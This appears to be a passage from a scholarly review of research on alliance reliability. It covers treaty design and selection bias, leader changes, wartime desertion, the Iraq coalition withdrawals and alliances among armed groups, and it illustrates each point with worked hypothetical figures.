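If democratic institutions restrain new leaders in general, the same pattern should appear in other areas of foreign policy. Leeds and Mattes therefore analysed alliances, votes in the United Nations General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. The results for votes and sanctions fitted their argument, but both democracies and non-democracies were more likely to change their trade relations when a leader with different supporters came to power.

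Two of the new areas help to address a doubt about the alliance result. Treaties seldom end, and governments may keep them out of habit or because international law makes leaving awkward. A vote at the United Nations does not commit a country to vote the same way the next year, so a new government could easily change how the country votes. Democracies remained more consistent even there, which suggests that their stability does not come only from the difficulty of leaving a treaty.

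Trade is the most informative of the four because democratic leaders do change trade policy, which limits the argument. Tariffs and trade agreements have large, visible effects on particular industries, and a party that depends on those industries has a strong reason to act soon after taking office. Alliances mostly affect a country as a whole. This difference may explain why democratic leaders leave alliances in place, although Leeds and Mattes's results do not prove it. If the explanation is right, an alliance that came to favour some domestic groups over others would be less secure in a democracy than the 2009 study implies. The 2022 book therefore makes the more limited general claim that democracies' foreign policies are no less stable than those of other states, and often more so.

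The result also depends on the restraints on leaders staying in place. The 2009 data end in 2001, and Goldgeier and Saunders argued in 2018 that the checks on American presidents in foreign policy had been weakening for years. A president who can withdraw from an agreement without the legislature's approval, and who needs only committed partisans to win, has more of the freedom that a dictator has to act on new supporters' wishes.

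A treaty's survival does not rule out the problem that Gartzke and Gleditsch described. They too stressed governments that serve new supporters, but a democratic leader can leave a treaty untouched and still decline to send troops, or bring home those a predecessor sent. The leader can often do this without repudiating the treaty, and may face fewer obstacles at home.

The form of government and the interests behind a leader seem to affect the survival of alliances in combination. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that alliances were at greater risk when a dictatorship passed from one group of backers to another, but they found no sign of this risk when the opposition won a democratic election. New interests can give a leader a reason to leave an alliance, and institutions affect how easily the leader can do so. An ally of a dictatorship therefore has good reason to find out who would succeed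 the present ruler and which groups the successor would depend on.

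## Treaty terms and the problem of selection

If some treaty terms make alliances last longer, governments could negotiate them as protection against a shift in power or a change of ruler in an allied dictatorship. Leeds and Savun's estimates suggest that such terms exist, since treaties that link military promises to other matters had a 62 per cent lower hazard of violation. But governments choose terms to suit their partner, and a trusted partner is less likely to break any treaty. Because of this selection problem, the lower hazard may come from the kind of states that sign linked treaties and not from the linkage.

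In a hypothetical set of 400 alliances, half are between friendly states and half are between wary ones. Over ten years, members violate 10 per cent of the friendly alliances and 40 per cent of the wary ones, and linkage does not affect either rate. But 70 per cent of the friendly pairs choose a linked treaty, compared with 30 per cent of the wary pairs.

| | Friendly pairs | Wary pairs | Violations | Share violated |
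|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked treaties | 140 | 60 | 14 + 24 = 38 | 19% |
| Unlinked treaties | 60 | 140 | 6 + 56 = 62 | 31% |

Comparing friendly pairs only with friendly pairs, and wary pairs only with wary pairs, would show that linkage has no effect on violations. A researcher who compared the two rows without separating the pairs this way would conclude that linkage reduces violations by 39 per cent. Separating them requires a measure of how much the two governments trusted each other when they signed, and none of Leeds and Savun's ten conditions provides one.

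The error runs in the opposite direction if wary pairs are more likely to choose linkage. With the proportions reversed, members would violate 31 per cent of the linked treaties and 19 per cent of the others, so a clause with no effect would appear to raise the risk of violation. A clause that halved the risk would appear to reduce it by only 18 per cent.

Selection would have to be strong to explain all of Leeds and Savun's estimate. Even if friendly pairs in the table never broke a treaty, linkage would appear to reduce violations by 57 per cent, less than the 62 per cent they estimate. To reach 62 per cent, friendly and wary governments would have to differ more in how often they choose linkage than they do in the table.

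### Who chooses which terms

Mattes (2012), in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, found that states with a record of breaking alliances get treaties with more precise obligations, more issue linkage and more military institutionalization, such as joint commands and defence commissions. This holds mainly when the allies are of similar strength. The finding suggests that governments insist on safeguards when they have most reason to worry. Safeguards would then look less effective than they are, and linkage may protect alliances between equals by more than the estimated 62 per cent.

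Democracies seem to protect themselves by promising less. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015) examined 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003, excluding pure nonaggression pacts, and found that 171 promised only consultation. With other conditions at their average values, the probability that a new alliance promises only consultation is 20 per cent if none of its founding members is a democracy, 35 per cent if half are, and 55 per cent if all are. The pattern remains when the researchers exclude alliances that involve the United States or the Cold War.

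They explain it by the dilemma an elected leader faces when an ally calls for help. Voters may punish the leader for entering a war or for breaking a treaty. A promise to consult avoids this dilemma. In their 1912 agreement, Britain and France stated that they had not committed themselves to fight together, although their military staffs were making joint plans. Either could have stayed out of the other's war without violating the agreement.

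Democracies also tend to limit the defence pacts they do sign. Of the 260 defence pacts in the sample, 116 apply only in specified circumstances, such as an attack by a particular adversary. The United States, for example, restricted its military obligations under the Southeast Asian defence treaty to "communist aggression", so it had no duty to help Pakistan in a war against India. The odds of such a limit are about 2.7 times as high in a pact among democracies as in one with no democracies. This result is less secure than the one for consultation because it is significant at the 5 per cent level only after Chiba and colleagues add their control variables.

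A state that promises less has fewer ways to break its word, and Leeds and Savun's models do not control for the type of promise. The lower hazard of violation they found for democratic members may therefore partly reflect lighter promises. We can estimate a rough upper limit on this bias by assuming that nobody ever violates a consultation pact and that all other alliances have a 4 per cent hazard of violation, whatever their members' form of government. If 20 per cent of alliances without democracies and 55 per cent of alliances of democracies promise only consultation, their average hazards are 3.2 and 1.8 per cent respectively. Democracy would then appear to reduce violations by 44 per cent, much less than the 79 per cent that Leeds and Savun's coefficients imply for two democracies. Democracies' preference for consultation can explain part of the difference between them and other states,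 but probably not most of it.

Chiba and colleagues also found that states with similar foreign policies were less likely to form alliances that required only consultation. These friendlier governments tended to choose stronger commitments, the reverse of what Mattes found for institutionalization and linkage. Selection can therefore bias estimates of the effect of treaty terms in either direction, so each term needs its own evidence.

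They conclude more generally that the states that would suffer most from breaking a promise take the most care to sign only what they expect to carry out. Their treaties will therefore seldom force them to act against their interests, and a researcher looking for cases in which this happened will find few. That scarcity is not evidence that treaties have no force, because these governments sign carefully partly to avoid the harm of going back on their word.

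A bad record also affects which states appear in the data. Leeds and Savun studied only bilateral alliances, and unreliable states may be less likely to get one. Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, counted each state's violations of bilateral alliances between 1919 and 1989 and examined the alliances it joined afterwards, up to 2001. Across 602 cases in which a state gained a new offensive or defensive alliance, each past violation made the new alliance about 4 per cent more likely to have three or more members. They compare this to investors spreading their risk, because the other members of a larger alliance can make up for one that fails to help.

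If unreliable states end up in larger alliances, a sample of only bilateral alliances will understate how often such states break treaties. This distortion is probably small, though, because a state with three past violations would be only about 12 per cent more likely to join a multilateral alliance.

Narang and LeVeck also found, in 1,832 annual observations of states with bilateral alliances, that one more violation by a state's least reliable ally was associated with about 5 per cent more bilateral alliances. They interpret this as hedging, but caution that causation could run the other way, because a state with many allies is more likely to have an unreliable one. If one potential ally in five has a poor record, the chance of having at least one such ally is 20 per cent for a state with one ally and 67 per cent for a state with five. If hedging occurs, it offers another reason why new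 outside alliances precede broken treaties in Leeds and Savun's data. A government that doubts its ally may sign with another state as a precaution, and the ally may then break the original treaty.

### Which terms keep allies from fighting each other

Some allies end up fighting each other. In *Allying for Peace*, Long, Nordstrom and Baek (2007) studied how treaty terms affected this risk between 1816 and 2001. They followed each pair of allies from the start of the alliance until both sides used force against each other, the pair stopped being allies, or the data ended. Of these 3,695 episodes, 135 ended in armed conflict, or about one for every 430 years that a pair spent as allies.

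The table gives the estimated change in the hazard of armed conflict. Brackets mark estimates that are not significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Treaty provision | Change in hazard |
|---|---|
| Each nonaggression promise, up to three | −37% |
| Each form of military institutionalization, up to three | −31% |
| Mediation or arbitration of disputes | (−31%) |
| A permanent organization | (+42%) |
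| A standing arbitration commission | +269% |

The three nonaggression promises are not to use force against an ally, not to help its enemies, and not to interfere in its domestic affairs. The forms of institutionalization are peacetime cooperation between the armed forces, an integrated command, and a joint military organization. Long and colleagues expected every provision in the table to prolong peace. They suggest that military integration does so by showing each ally how strong the other is, which makes the miscalculations that lead to war less likely.

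Arbitration commissions probably do not cause the nearly fourfold increase in the risk of fighting associated with them. Long and colleagues suggest that allies may create such bodies because they already have serious disagreements, which the commissions then fail to resolve. The 1939 pact between Germany and the Soviet Union, for instance, provided for arbitration commissions if friendly discussion failed. Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later, for reasons that probably had little to do with the arbitration clause.

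Selection may make nonaggression promises look less effective than they are. Long and colleagues cite Levy's argument that states sign such treaties when they have a high chance of fighting each other. If so, the promises were associated with longer peace even though the pairs that made them were unusually likely to fight. But a government may also add a second or third promise because it trusts its partner, so the bias could run in either direction.

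The evidence that mediation provisions have an effect is weaker than Long and colleagues conclude. Treaties with these provisions often also contain nonaggression promises and create permanent organizations, which makes the separate effects hard to estimate. Long and colleagues therefore tested whether all three effects were zero, rejected that hypothesis, and counted the result as evidence for mediation. But nonaggression was already significant on its own, so the joint test would probably have given the same result even if mediation had no effect.

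Large treaties also complicate the analysis, because an alliance of twenty states contains 190 pairs, most of them bound by the same terms. The standard errors account for repeated observations of the same pair, but not for many pairs sharing a treaty. A few regional organizations could therefore strongly influence the results, and the estimates are probably less certain than they appear.

Long and colleagues also fitted a second model, which corrects for the fact that states do not become allies at random. The results were similar, but the correction covers only whether a pair allied. As they acknowledge, it does not cover the choice of terms, which is the selection problem that matters here. The second model also counts a provision as present throughout if the pair had it at any time. Pairs that stayed at peace longer had more time to add provisions, so this method could make a useless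 provision appear to prolong peace. The first model avoids that error by updating the terms each year.

### Why coordinated alliances break more often

In Leeds and Savun's study, each step up in peacetime military coordination doubled the hazard of violation, although Long and colleagues found that similar arrangements reduced the risk of fighting. Selection could explain the doubling if wary governments demand coordination to watch and control their partners. Mattes's findings support this account, and so does the history of the American alliance with South Korea. According to Leppo's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Crafting Commitment*, President Syngman Rhee refused to sign the Korean War armistice and released thousands of North Korean prisoners on his own authority. American officials feared that he would draw them into another war, so they wanted vaguer promises of support and more control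 over the forces in the area.

That alliance has lasted for more than seventy years, so coordination that begins in distrust need not end in a broken treaty. Leppo also found that distrust is only one source of coordination. He studied bilateral defence pacts between strong and weak states since the Second World War, and scored each state's reliability from its past violations, peacefulness, political stability and political similarity to its partner. Institutionalization was higher when the weak state was either very unreliable or very reliable than when it was in between. If this pattern is general, closely coordinated alliances include some between partners who distrust each other and some between partners who trust each other unusually well.

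Wariness would also need a very large effect to double the hazard by itself. If 60 per cent of closely coordinated alliances were wary, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, wary alliances would have to break at about six times the rate of others. Mattes also found that unreliable states get more linked treaties, so wariness should raise the hazard for those too, yet members broke them less often. Either linkage protects alliances enough to outweigh the distrust, or friendly governments choose linkage often enough to hide the effect of distrust.

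Leeds and Savun suggest another explanation, that ambitious plans collapse early, as Syria and Libya's did. Since the effect of coordination does not seem to vary with an alliance's age, a variant of their idea fits the evidence better. A treaty with many obligations gives its members more to violate in any year. If each major obligation has a 2 per cent chance of being broken annually, a treaty with one has a 2 per cent hazard and a treaty with three independent ones has a hazard of nearly 6 per cent. The second treaty's members might be just as willing to defend each other as the first's.

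Coordination might also cause friction, because allies who share commands and bases have more to quarrel about. Long and colleagues found a lower risk of fighting between coordinated allies, which seems to be evidence against this, but they stopped following each pair when its alliance ended and so could have missed fighting that broke out later. Suppose 20 out of 100 closely coordinated pairs quarrel and renounce their treaties, and four of those 20 fight a year later. The study would not count those four conflicts. Coordination could therefore make allies more likely to end their alliance and still appear to make them less likely to fight.

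Friction is nevertheless the least convincing of the three explanations. If working together regularly drove allies apart, it should also have done so during the Cold War, when many alliances had permanent arrangements, but Chen found no significant effect of coordination after 1945. Wary partners and the larger number of obligations are more plausible causes, and two simple checks would help to distinguish them. If wariness is responsible, the effect of coordination should shrink once a model includes the members' past violations, and it should be largest between equals. If the number of obligations is responsible, members should mostly have broken the coordination clauses while still honouring the promise to defend each other. A government would not make its alliance safer by removing the coordination in either case.

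### Designs that could separate cause from selection

Controlling for past violations would help, but datasets omit some of what governments know about a partner. *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?* (Campbell 2019) addressed the same problem in research on deterrence. Studies had found that states with defensive allies are attacked less often. But a state's enemies and the reliability of its potential friends affect both whether it finds allies and whether it is attacked. Researchers can measure an enemy's strength and distance much more easily than its intentions.

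Campbell estimated two equations together on data from 1816 to 2000. One predicts whether a state has an ally obliged to defend it against a given challenger, and the other predicts whether that challenger starts a dispute. Estimating them together allows the unexplained parts of the two outcomes to be correlated. For example, if states with more allies than predicted also face more disputes than predicted, an unmeasured threat may explain both.

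The method works best with an instrument, a variable that affects the risk of attack only by affecting whether a state has allies. Campbell used infant mortality, reasoning that a government under pressure to spend more on public services may seek allies so that it can spend less on defence. With this model, he found that alliances neither deterred nor provoked attacks.

That conclusion depends on an assumption that the data cannot confirm. High infant mortality may also indicate a weak government, which a challenger might see as an easy target. Campbell controls for income, civil war and military capabilities to rule out such links, but he cannot show that he has ruled out all of them. His result gives reason to distrust estimates that ignore selection, but it does not prove that alliances have no effect on conflict.

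Infant mortality would be a poor instrument for studying how long alliances last. The budget pressure that led a government to seek an ally continues after the signing, and when it eases, the government may no longer need the alliance. A suitable instrument would have to affect an alliance's duration only through the treaty's wording. One possibility is a foreign ministry's standard text. If officials used the same draft with every partner for some years and then replaced it for reasons unrelated to those partners, treaties from before and after the change would differ in their terms but not, on average, in how much the signatories trusted each other. Researchers would also have to account for anything else that changed between the two periods.

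Another approach is to compare the same allies before and after they amend their treaty, which removes lasting differences between pairs, such as geography or a long friendship. But allies usually amend a treaty because something in their relationship has changed, and that change may affect whether the alliance survives. There are also few cases, since members substantially amended only sixteen of the treaties in Leeds and Savun's sample.

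Only an experiment can assign treaty terms at random. Leppo gave students at the University of Georgia descriptions of an American alliance that varied in how precise the treaty was and how serious a threat the allies faced. Precise terms made respondents more likely to say that abandoning the ally would harm the United States' reputation and that the country had to meet its obligation. A greater threat increased the expected damage to reputation but not the sense of obligation. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, the effect of precision cannot be due to differences in how friendly the partners were.

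In a second stage, some respondents learned that the weaker ally wanted more autonomy and less military integration. They felt less obliged to help it, although the drop was smaller if the original treaty was precise. This suggests that asking to renegotiate a treaty for looser terms may weaken the partner's commitment even if the treaty survives. Data on treaties would not reveal this effect.

A separate survey in South Korea varied whether a powerful ally's new leader supported the alliance. When the leader opposed it, respondents wanted less military integration and did not want more precise terms. Mattes found that states facing an unreliable partner got treaties with more of both, which would suggest the opposite response. The difference may arise because the respondents were citizens of a weaker ally, whereas Mattes's pattern holds mainly between equals. It may also arise because citizens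 answering a survey do not need the other government's consent.

These experiments show that a treaty's terms can change how people judge a broken promise, which is one way a treaty could constrain a government. They do not measure whether governments keep their treaties. Leppo also used historical data on conflict, where selection remains a problem. He found that alliances with more precise and more institutionalized treaties experienced more militarized disputes. He suggests that allies may deepen a treaty because they expect a conflict, or that a deeper treaty may encourage them to take risks. His statistical correction, like that of Long and colleagues, accounts for which states become allies but not for how deep a treaty they choose, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

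## Which allies desert in wartime

Most of the studies so far count an alliance as intact while the treaty stays in force. War is a harder test, because a member must decide whether to risk its own soldiers for a partner. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) found that states kept their wartime commitments about 75 per cent of the time between 1816 and 1944.

She explains the other 25 per cent by arguing that having an ally is a burden, so leaders who expect to break a promise have little reason to make one. Most signed alliances should therefore be reliable. Violations should come mainly from states that lose little by breaking their word, or from changes that nobody foresaw at the signing.

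Leeds found that changes in power strongly predict broken promises, which fits the second explanation well. However, some of the measured change may result from the crisis itself, because measures of national power usually include troop numbers and military spending, and both rise as governments prepare for war.

Changes in how a state makes policy also predicted broken promises. Major powers and non-democracies were more likely to violate their treaties, and Leeds argues that this is because both lose less by doing so. Her result for democracies conflicts with that of Gartzke and Gleditsch, who found that democracies were less likely than other states to intervene for their allies.

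### Why the count of kept promises varies

*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the count beyond 1945 and found that states kept their promises far less often in the later period. The 75 per cent figure therefore applies only to the period up to 1944 and is a poor guide to alliances in general.

A lower rate of kept promises does not necessarily mean that allies became less trustworthy, because enemies help decide which alliances go to war. Suppose there are 100 firm alliances, whose members would keep 90 per cent of their promises, and 100 weak ones, whose members would keep 40 per cent. If enemies attack 10 of the firm alliances and 20 of the weak ones, allies keep 17 promises out of 30, or 57 per cent. If the firm alliances later deter every attack and enemies still attack 20 weak ones, the rate falls to 40 per cent, even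 though the average alliance is as reliable as before.

The Cold War may have had this effect, since the alliances with the strongest guarantees faced few direct attacks. Leeds's earlier period has the same selection bias, so her 75 per cent probably understates how often allies would have kept their promises if enemies had attacked at random.

Leeds and Anac (2005), in *Alliance Institutionalization and Alliance Performance*, did not find that military institutionalization, such as training and planning together before a war, makes allies more likely to honour a treaty once war comes. Peacetime coordination did not protect treaties in Leeds and Savun's data either.

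### Leaving a war already under way

According to Mello's *Paths towards coalition defection* (2019), Weisiger argued in *When Do States Abandon Coalition Partners during War?* (2016) that states are more likely to abandon a wartime coalition if they fight on a separate front from their partners, and if the coalition's prospects are poor.

An ally that fights on its own front can leave a war more easily, because it can agree a ceasefire there while the war goes on elsewhere. An army that shares a line with its partners cannot stop fighting without opening a gap, and its own soldiers may be caught in the collapse. The enemy also gains more from a ceasefire on a separate front, because it can move its troops to the other front at once.

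Both conditions were present when Russia left the First World War. Russia fought Germany in the east, far from the British and French armies, and its forces were disintegrating when the Soviet government made a separate peace in March 1918. But that government had also just taken power in a revolution and renounced the old regime's alliances. One case cannot show how much each cause contributed, so it is useful to compare many wars.

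States rarely choose their fronts at random, which is a problem even for a large comparison. Allies who fight in different places often want different things from the war, and a state that has taken the province it wanted may stop fighting for that reason alone. A researcher would have to measure each member's aims to separate the effects of geography and diverging interests. It would also help to follow coalitions whose armies merged or separated during the war while their aims stayed the same.

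The argument about prospects fits Walt's example of Spain and Prussia, which left the First Coalition after French victories.

### How an enemy splits a coalition

An enemy can use these weaknesses by offering one member a separate deal. Suppose two states are fighting alongside a stronger partner. Each values victory at 10 units, expects to spend 3 more units on the war, and sees a 50 per cent chance of winning. Staying is worth 2 units to each (half of 10, minus 3), so the enemy must offer one of them a peace worth more than 2.

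If that state accepts and the chance of victory falls to 35 per cent, staying is worth only 0.5 to the other, so the enemy can win it over with about a quarter of what it offered the first. A military setback has a similar effect. If the chance of victory had been 40 per cent from the start, the first state would have left for anything worth more than 1. The enemy can therefore induce desertion with smaller offers when an alliance's prospects are poor, and each desertion worsens the prospects of those who stay.

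The enemy has trouble making its offer believable, because once the coalition has broken up, nobody may be left to stop it from taking back what it gave. If the first state thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the enemy will keep its word, and expects to get nothing otherwise, an offer of 3 units is worth 1.8 to it and it will stay in the war.

Political scientists call such efforts wedge strategies. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, Timothy Crawford argues that they are most likely to have significant effects when they use selective accommodation, meaning concessions or compensation that detach or neutralize a potential adversary. One of his cases is Britain's efforts to keep Spain from cooperating with Nazi Germany. He also argues that threats tend to push enemies closer together, but Izumikawa replies that many historical cases contradict this. In Izumikawa's theory, states trying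 to divide a coalition usually prefer rewards but turn to coercion when they perceive a grave threat.

*Major Power Rivalry and Wedge Strategy of Concessions* (2026) studies when major powers make such offers. Money given to a rival's ally may end up strengthening the rival. In the paper's theory, a major power therefore waits until relations between the ally and its protector have rapidly worsened, because the two are then less likely to use the aid together against the donor.

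The 2024 draft of the study tests this on economic aid between 1960 and 2010. It covers aid from the United States, Britain and France to allies of Russia and China, and aid from Russia and China to allies of the other three. Relations between an ally and its protector are measured by the gap between their voting positions at the United Nations. When that gap widened, the protector's rival tended to give the ally more aid the following year.

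Turkey's quarrel with the United States over Cyprus illustrates the sequence. Turkey wanted to intervene after violence broke out there in 1963, but President Johnson warned that its NATO allies might not protect it if the Soviet Union responded. Soviet aid to Turkey rose sharply in 1965, after the quarrel had begun, and the draft finds no evidence that Moscow helped start it.

This evidence concerns peacetime aid, not separate deals in war. The draft also assumes that any aid to a rival's ally is at least partly an attempt to divide, and it does not test whether the attempts succeed. Its main lesson for the study of desertion is that if rivals make their offers where a rift already exists, a state that takes an offer and then deserts might have deserted anyway. Simply comparing allies that received offers with allies that did not would then overstate the offers' effect.

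### New leaders and troop withdrawals

Since 1945, states have often fought in coalitions assembled for a single operation. *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, 2015) covers 43 of these coalitions, each with more than 1,000 soldiers and a mission of combat or intimidation. It excludes the state that led each operation, because that state has more at stake, and follows the remaining 143 national contributions. Nineteen ended in desertion, defined as withdrawing troops or changing their mission before the lead state did so and in disagreement with it.

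They give three reasons why a new leader should be more likely to leave. The new leader may never have favoured the operation. He or she may also judge bad news about it more objectively, not having made the original decision. And the leader's supporters and foreign allies may forgive him or her for ending a commitment that somebody else made.

A new leader came to power during 33 of the 143 contributions, and in the basic models this raised the probability of desertion by about 10 percentage points. The table gives predicted probabilities from a model that allows the effects of new leaders and elections to differ between democracies and other states. The predictions set all other conditions at their medians, which is why most are well below the overall desertion rate of 13 per cent.

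| Contributing state | New leader | Same leader |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, election during the operation | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Democracy, no election | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Non-democracy, election during the operation | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| Non-democracy, no election | 13.1% | 5.9% |

A new leader roughly doubles the risk in every row. But new leaders in democracies usually arrive through elections, so it is more realistic to compare a democracy that has neither a new leader nor an election with one that has both. The risk then rises more than sixfold, from 0.8 to 5.1 per cent. Democracies look much more reliable than other states when neither holds an election, but that advantage nearly disappears when both do.

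One bias in the design works against the finding that links new leaders to desertion, because a state that leaves early has less time to acquire a new leader. If the chance of a new leader is 20 per cent each year, it is 67 per cent over five years. New leaders would therefore be more common among the states that stayed, even if they had no influence on the decision. Pilster and colleagues found the opposite pattern in models that did not control for how long each contribution lasted, which makes the result more convincing. The same problem undermines their finding that states become less likely to desert the longer they take part, because deserting itself cuts a contribution short.

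New leaders also do not arrive at random. A war that is going badly may both bring down a government and drive its troops home. To make the comparison fairer, Pilster and colleagues paired each of the 33 contributions that had a change of leader with a similar one that had none. The effect remained, but only seven of the pairs seem to have differed in whether the state deserted. If new leaders made no difference, those seven would split six to one or wider, in either direction, about 12 per cent of the time. Pilster and colleagues also did not match the pairs on how the war was going, which they acknowledge their data leave out.

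One study compares South Korea and Australia in the Vietnam War in detail. Park Chung-hee ruled South Korea throughout and kept his troops there until American operations ended in 1973, despite more than 4,600 deaths. Australia had four prime ministers in the same period. The first two wanted to fight communism far from Australia's shores, but the third, John Gorton, preferred forces based at home and announced a gradual withdrawal in December 1969.

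All four prime ministers came from the Liberal Party, so the change that mattered was in personal beliefs, and data on leaders' sources of support would have shown no change. The comparison is imperfect because South Korea earned much more from the war than Australia did, and because the United States had begun withdrawing its own troops months before Gorton's announcement.

### Democracies in the Iraq coalition

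Mello studied 51 leaders of 29 democracies that sent troops to the American-led coalition in Iraq between 2003 and 2008. Eighteen of the leaders announced a full withdrawal well before the coalition's mandate ended.

He used Qualitative Comparative Analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions and does not estimate the average effect of any of them. It works in four steps:

1. The researcher scores how far each case belongs to a category, from 0 to 1. Gordon Brown, who succeeded Tony Blair without an election, scores 0.6 as a new leader, while a leader who won an election scores 1.
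2. A table lists every possible combination of conditions. Mello's five conditions (a new leader, an upcoming election, a left-wing government, a small military commitment and deaths in Iraq) produce 32 combinations, of which 25 occurred.
3. The researcher keeps the combinations that led to withdrawal with few or no exceptions. Nine passed this test.
4. A procedure from Boolean algebra then removes conditions that make no difference. New left-wing leaders withdrew whether their countries had suffered deaths, as Spain and Slovakia had, or not, as in Australia and Italy. Deaths therefore drop out of that combination.

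Four routes to withdrawal remained:

- a new left-wing leader;
- deaths in Iraq;
- a leader from outside the left who had made the original decision to send troops;
- a leader who had made that decision but sent few troops for the size of the country's military budget.

Each route also requires that no election was close. Together they account for 16 of the 18 withdrawals, and every leader who fit one of them withdrew.

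That perfect record depends on how Mello coded elections. A leader who withdrew counts as facing an election only if the withdrawal was announced within two months of one. A leader who stayed counts as facing an election if one took place at any time during the leader's tenure before June 2008. By these rules, 2 of the 18 who withdrew faced an election, compared with 29 of the 33 who stayed. If the second rule applied to everyone, at least 12 of the 18 would count as facing an election, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

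The routes also depend heavily on the election condition. Seventeen leaders from outside the left had made the original decision to send troops. All eight without an "upcoming election" withdrew, but only one of the nine with one did. Without this condition, the route would cover all 17 leaders, of whom nine withdrew, and would be a poor predictor of desertion.

Mello concludes that leaders preferred to withdraw when the next election was still some way off, but two of the 18 announcements came in the last two months before an election. If leaders had chosen their dates without regard to a four-year electoral cycle, fewer than one would be expected in that period. Tago (2009) found that elections hastened withdrawal from the same coalition. Two announcements are too few to show this, but they do not suggest that leaders avoided withdrawing before elections either.

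A count based on the scores Mello publishes for each leader shows that new leaders withdrew in 8 of 22 cases (36 per cent) and leaders who had sent the troops withdrew in 10 of 29 (34 per cent). A new leader therefore seems to make no difference on average, but differences appear when the cases are separated by party and by how the leader took office.

| Leader | Left-wing leaders who withdrew | Other leaders who withdrew |
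|---|---|---|
| Made the decision to send troops | 1 of 12 | 9 of 17 |
| Won office later in an election | 4 of 4 | 2 of 9 |
| Took over later after a resignation | 1 of 7 | 1 of 2 |

All four left-wing leaders who won office in an election had replaced leaders from outside the left, and all four withdrew. Six of the seven who took over after a resignation had replaced another left-wing leader, and only one of the seven withdrew. Withdrawal seems to depend on whether power passed to a different political camp. If the 18 withdrawals had been spread among the 51 leaders at random, the chance that all four elected left-wing leaders would withdraw would have been about 1 per cent. That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because the group is small and was picked out after the results were known.

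The average for new leaders is also misleadingly low. When the leader who had sent the troops withdrew them, the country usually left the sample, so most new leaders took over deployments that had already survived one government. As with alliances, the fragile ones tended to end early, leaving mostly sturdier ones in the sample.

On average, deaths in Iraq made little difference to whether leaders withdrew. Of the leaders whose countries suffered deaths there, 38 per cent withdrew, compared with 32 per cent of the others. Deployment size was more clearly associated with withdrawal, as 47 per cent of leaders with proportionately small deployments withdrew, compared with 28 per cent of those with larger ones. Small contributors may have cared less about the operation from the start, so sending more troops would not necessarily have kept them in it.

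Withdrawals also came in clusters. Five of the 18 announcements fell between 16 March and 21 April 2004, in the weeks after Spain's election. Honduras, whose soldiers served in a Spanish-led brigade, announced its departure two days after the Spanish vote. The clustering fits the idea that each departure makes the next one easier, although all five governments were also watching the same war get worse. Insurgents put direct pressure on the Philippines by kidnapping a Filipino contractor and threatening to behead him unless the country withdrew, and the government gave in. Its contingent had only about 50 people, so staying would have added little to the coalition's military strength.

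### Peacetime and wartime predictors compared

Leeds's wartime results agree with the peacetime ones. In both, changes in a member's power or in how it is governed predict broken promises, and democracies are more reliable. Some of this agreement may come from shared cases, because Leeds and Savun's count of violations does not exclude treaties that a member broke in wartime.

In peacetime, alliances between a major and a minor power had a lower hazard of violation than alliances between equals, yet Leeds found major powers more likely to break their promises in war. Both findings can be true of the same state, because a major power may gladly keep a treaty that gives it bases and still decide that its small partner is not worth a war. In peacetime data, that alliance would count as a success until the partner asked for help.

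Changes of government also affect treaties and troop deployments differently. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found no sign that democracies abandon treaties when a different party takes power, but such changes led several countries to withdraw their troops from Iraq. Recalling troops is a smaller step than renouncing a treaty. Spain left Iraq in 2004 but stayed in NATO, so a dataset of treaties would show no change in its alliance with the United States.

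The enemy's strength may have opposite effects in peacetime and in war. In peacetime, an alliance seems to be in more danger when the threat recedes. Once the allies are fighting, the danger is that the enemy starts to win and each member looks for its own way out. To predict how a stronger enemy will affect an alliance, a forecaster therefore needs to know whether the war has begun.

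## Alliances between armed groups that fight governments

Rebel and militant groups usually have fewer soldiers, less money and fewer informants than the government they fight. They cannot ratify a treaty or take a dispute to court, and few have a recognized border to protect them while they recover from a betrayal. If the conditions that end alliances between states also end alliances between these groups, the reason probably has little to do with treaty law or diplomacy.

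Comparing these alliances with treaty alliances requires a looser definition of the word. Researchers who study armed groups count any cooperation between two groups as an alliance, with or without written terms, so their data describe what partners do rather than the signed agreements recorded in treaty data.

Bacon (2015), in *Hurdles to International Terrorist Alliances*, warns that an alliance may bring a group more pressure from the security services, alienate its supporters and increase the risk of betrayal. Groups take these risks because allies supply weapons, money, recruits and skills. Kahn (2025), in *No Time to Die*, finds that terrorist groups that cooperate with others survive longer.

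### How researchers record a secret alliance

*Honor Among Thieves* (Blair, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed data on how these alliances begin and end. Its dataset, MGAR, covers 1950 to 2016 and has one entry for each pair of groups in each year. Coders look for five kinds of material help: money, weapons and other goods, training, personnel for operations, and the use of territory. An alliance is material if the groups exchange any of these, and rhetorical if they only declare support for each other.

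For each kind of help in a given year, coders enter 2 if they have specific evidence of it, 1 if they have to infer it, and 0 if they find no evidence. If sources report payments in 1990 and 1992 but don't mention 1991, a coder who sees no sign that payments stopped may enter 1 for that year.

Alliances are very rare in these data. Of about 7.4 million entries, 4,979 record a material alliance and 748 a rhetorical one, which together is about one entry in 1,300.

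In MGAR, an alliance ends when two groups that were allied in one year are not allied in the next, even if neither has renounced it. An alliance that disappears from the sources is therefore likely to count as over unless a coder has grounds to infer that it continued. In ATOP, by contrast, a forgotten treaty without an end date stays in force.

### Shared ideology and repression

*Honor Among Thieves* (2021) argues that a shared ideology helps groups keep cooperating when the state gives them strong reasons to defect. It names four ways a shared ideology could do this: monitoring by a common community, shared authority structures, trust, and transnational networks.

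A shared community of supporters should matter most under repression, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose cooperating with an ally is worth 3 units to a group, and the police offer it 2 to inform on that ally. The group stays loyal whatever its ideology. If a harsher government raises the offer to 5, the group will inform, unless it shares a community of supporters with its ally and would lose support worth, say, 3 units. Informing would then be worth only 2, less than cooperating.

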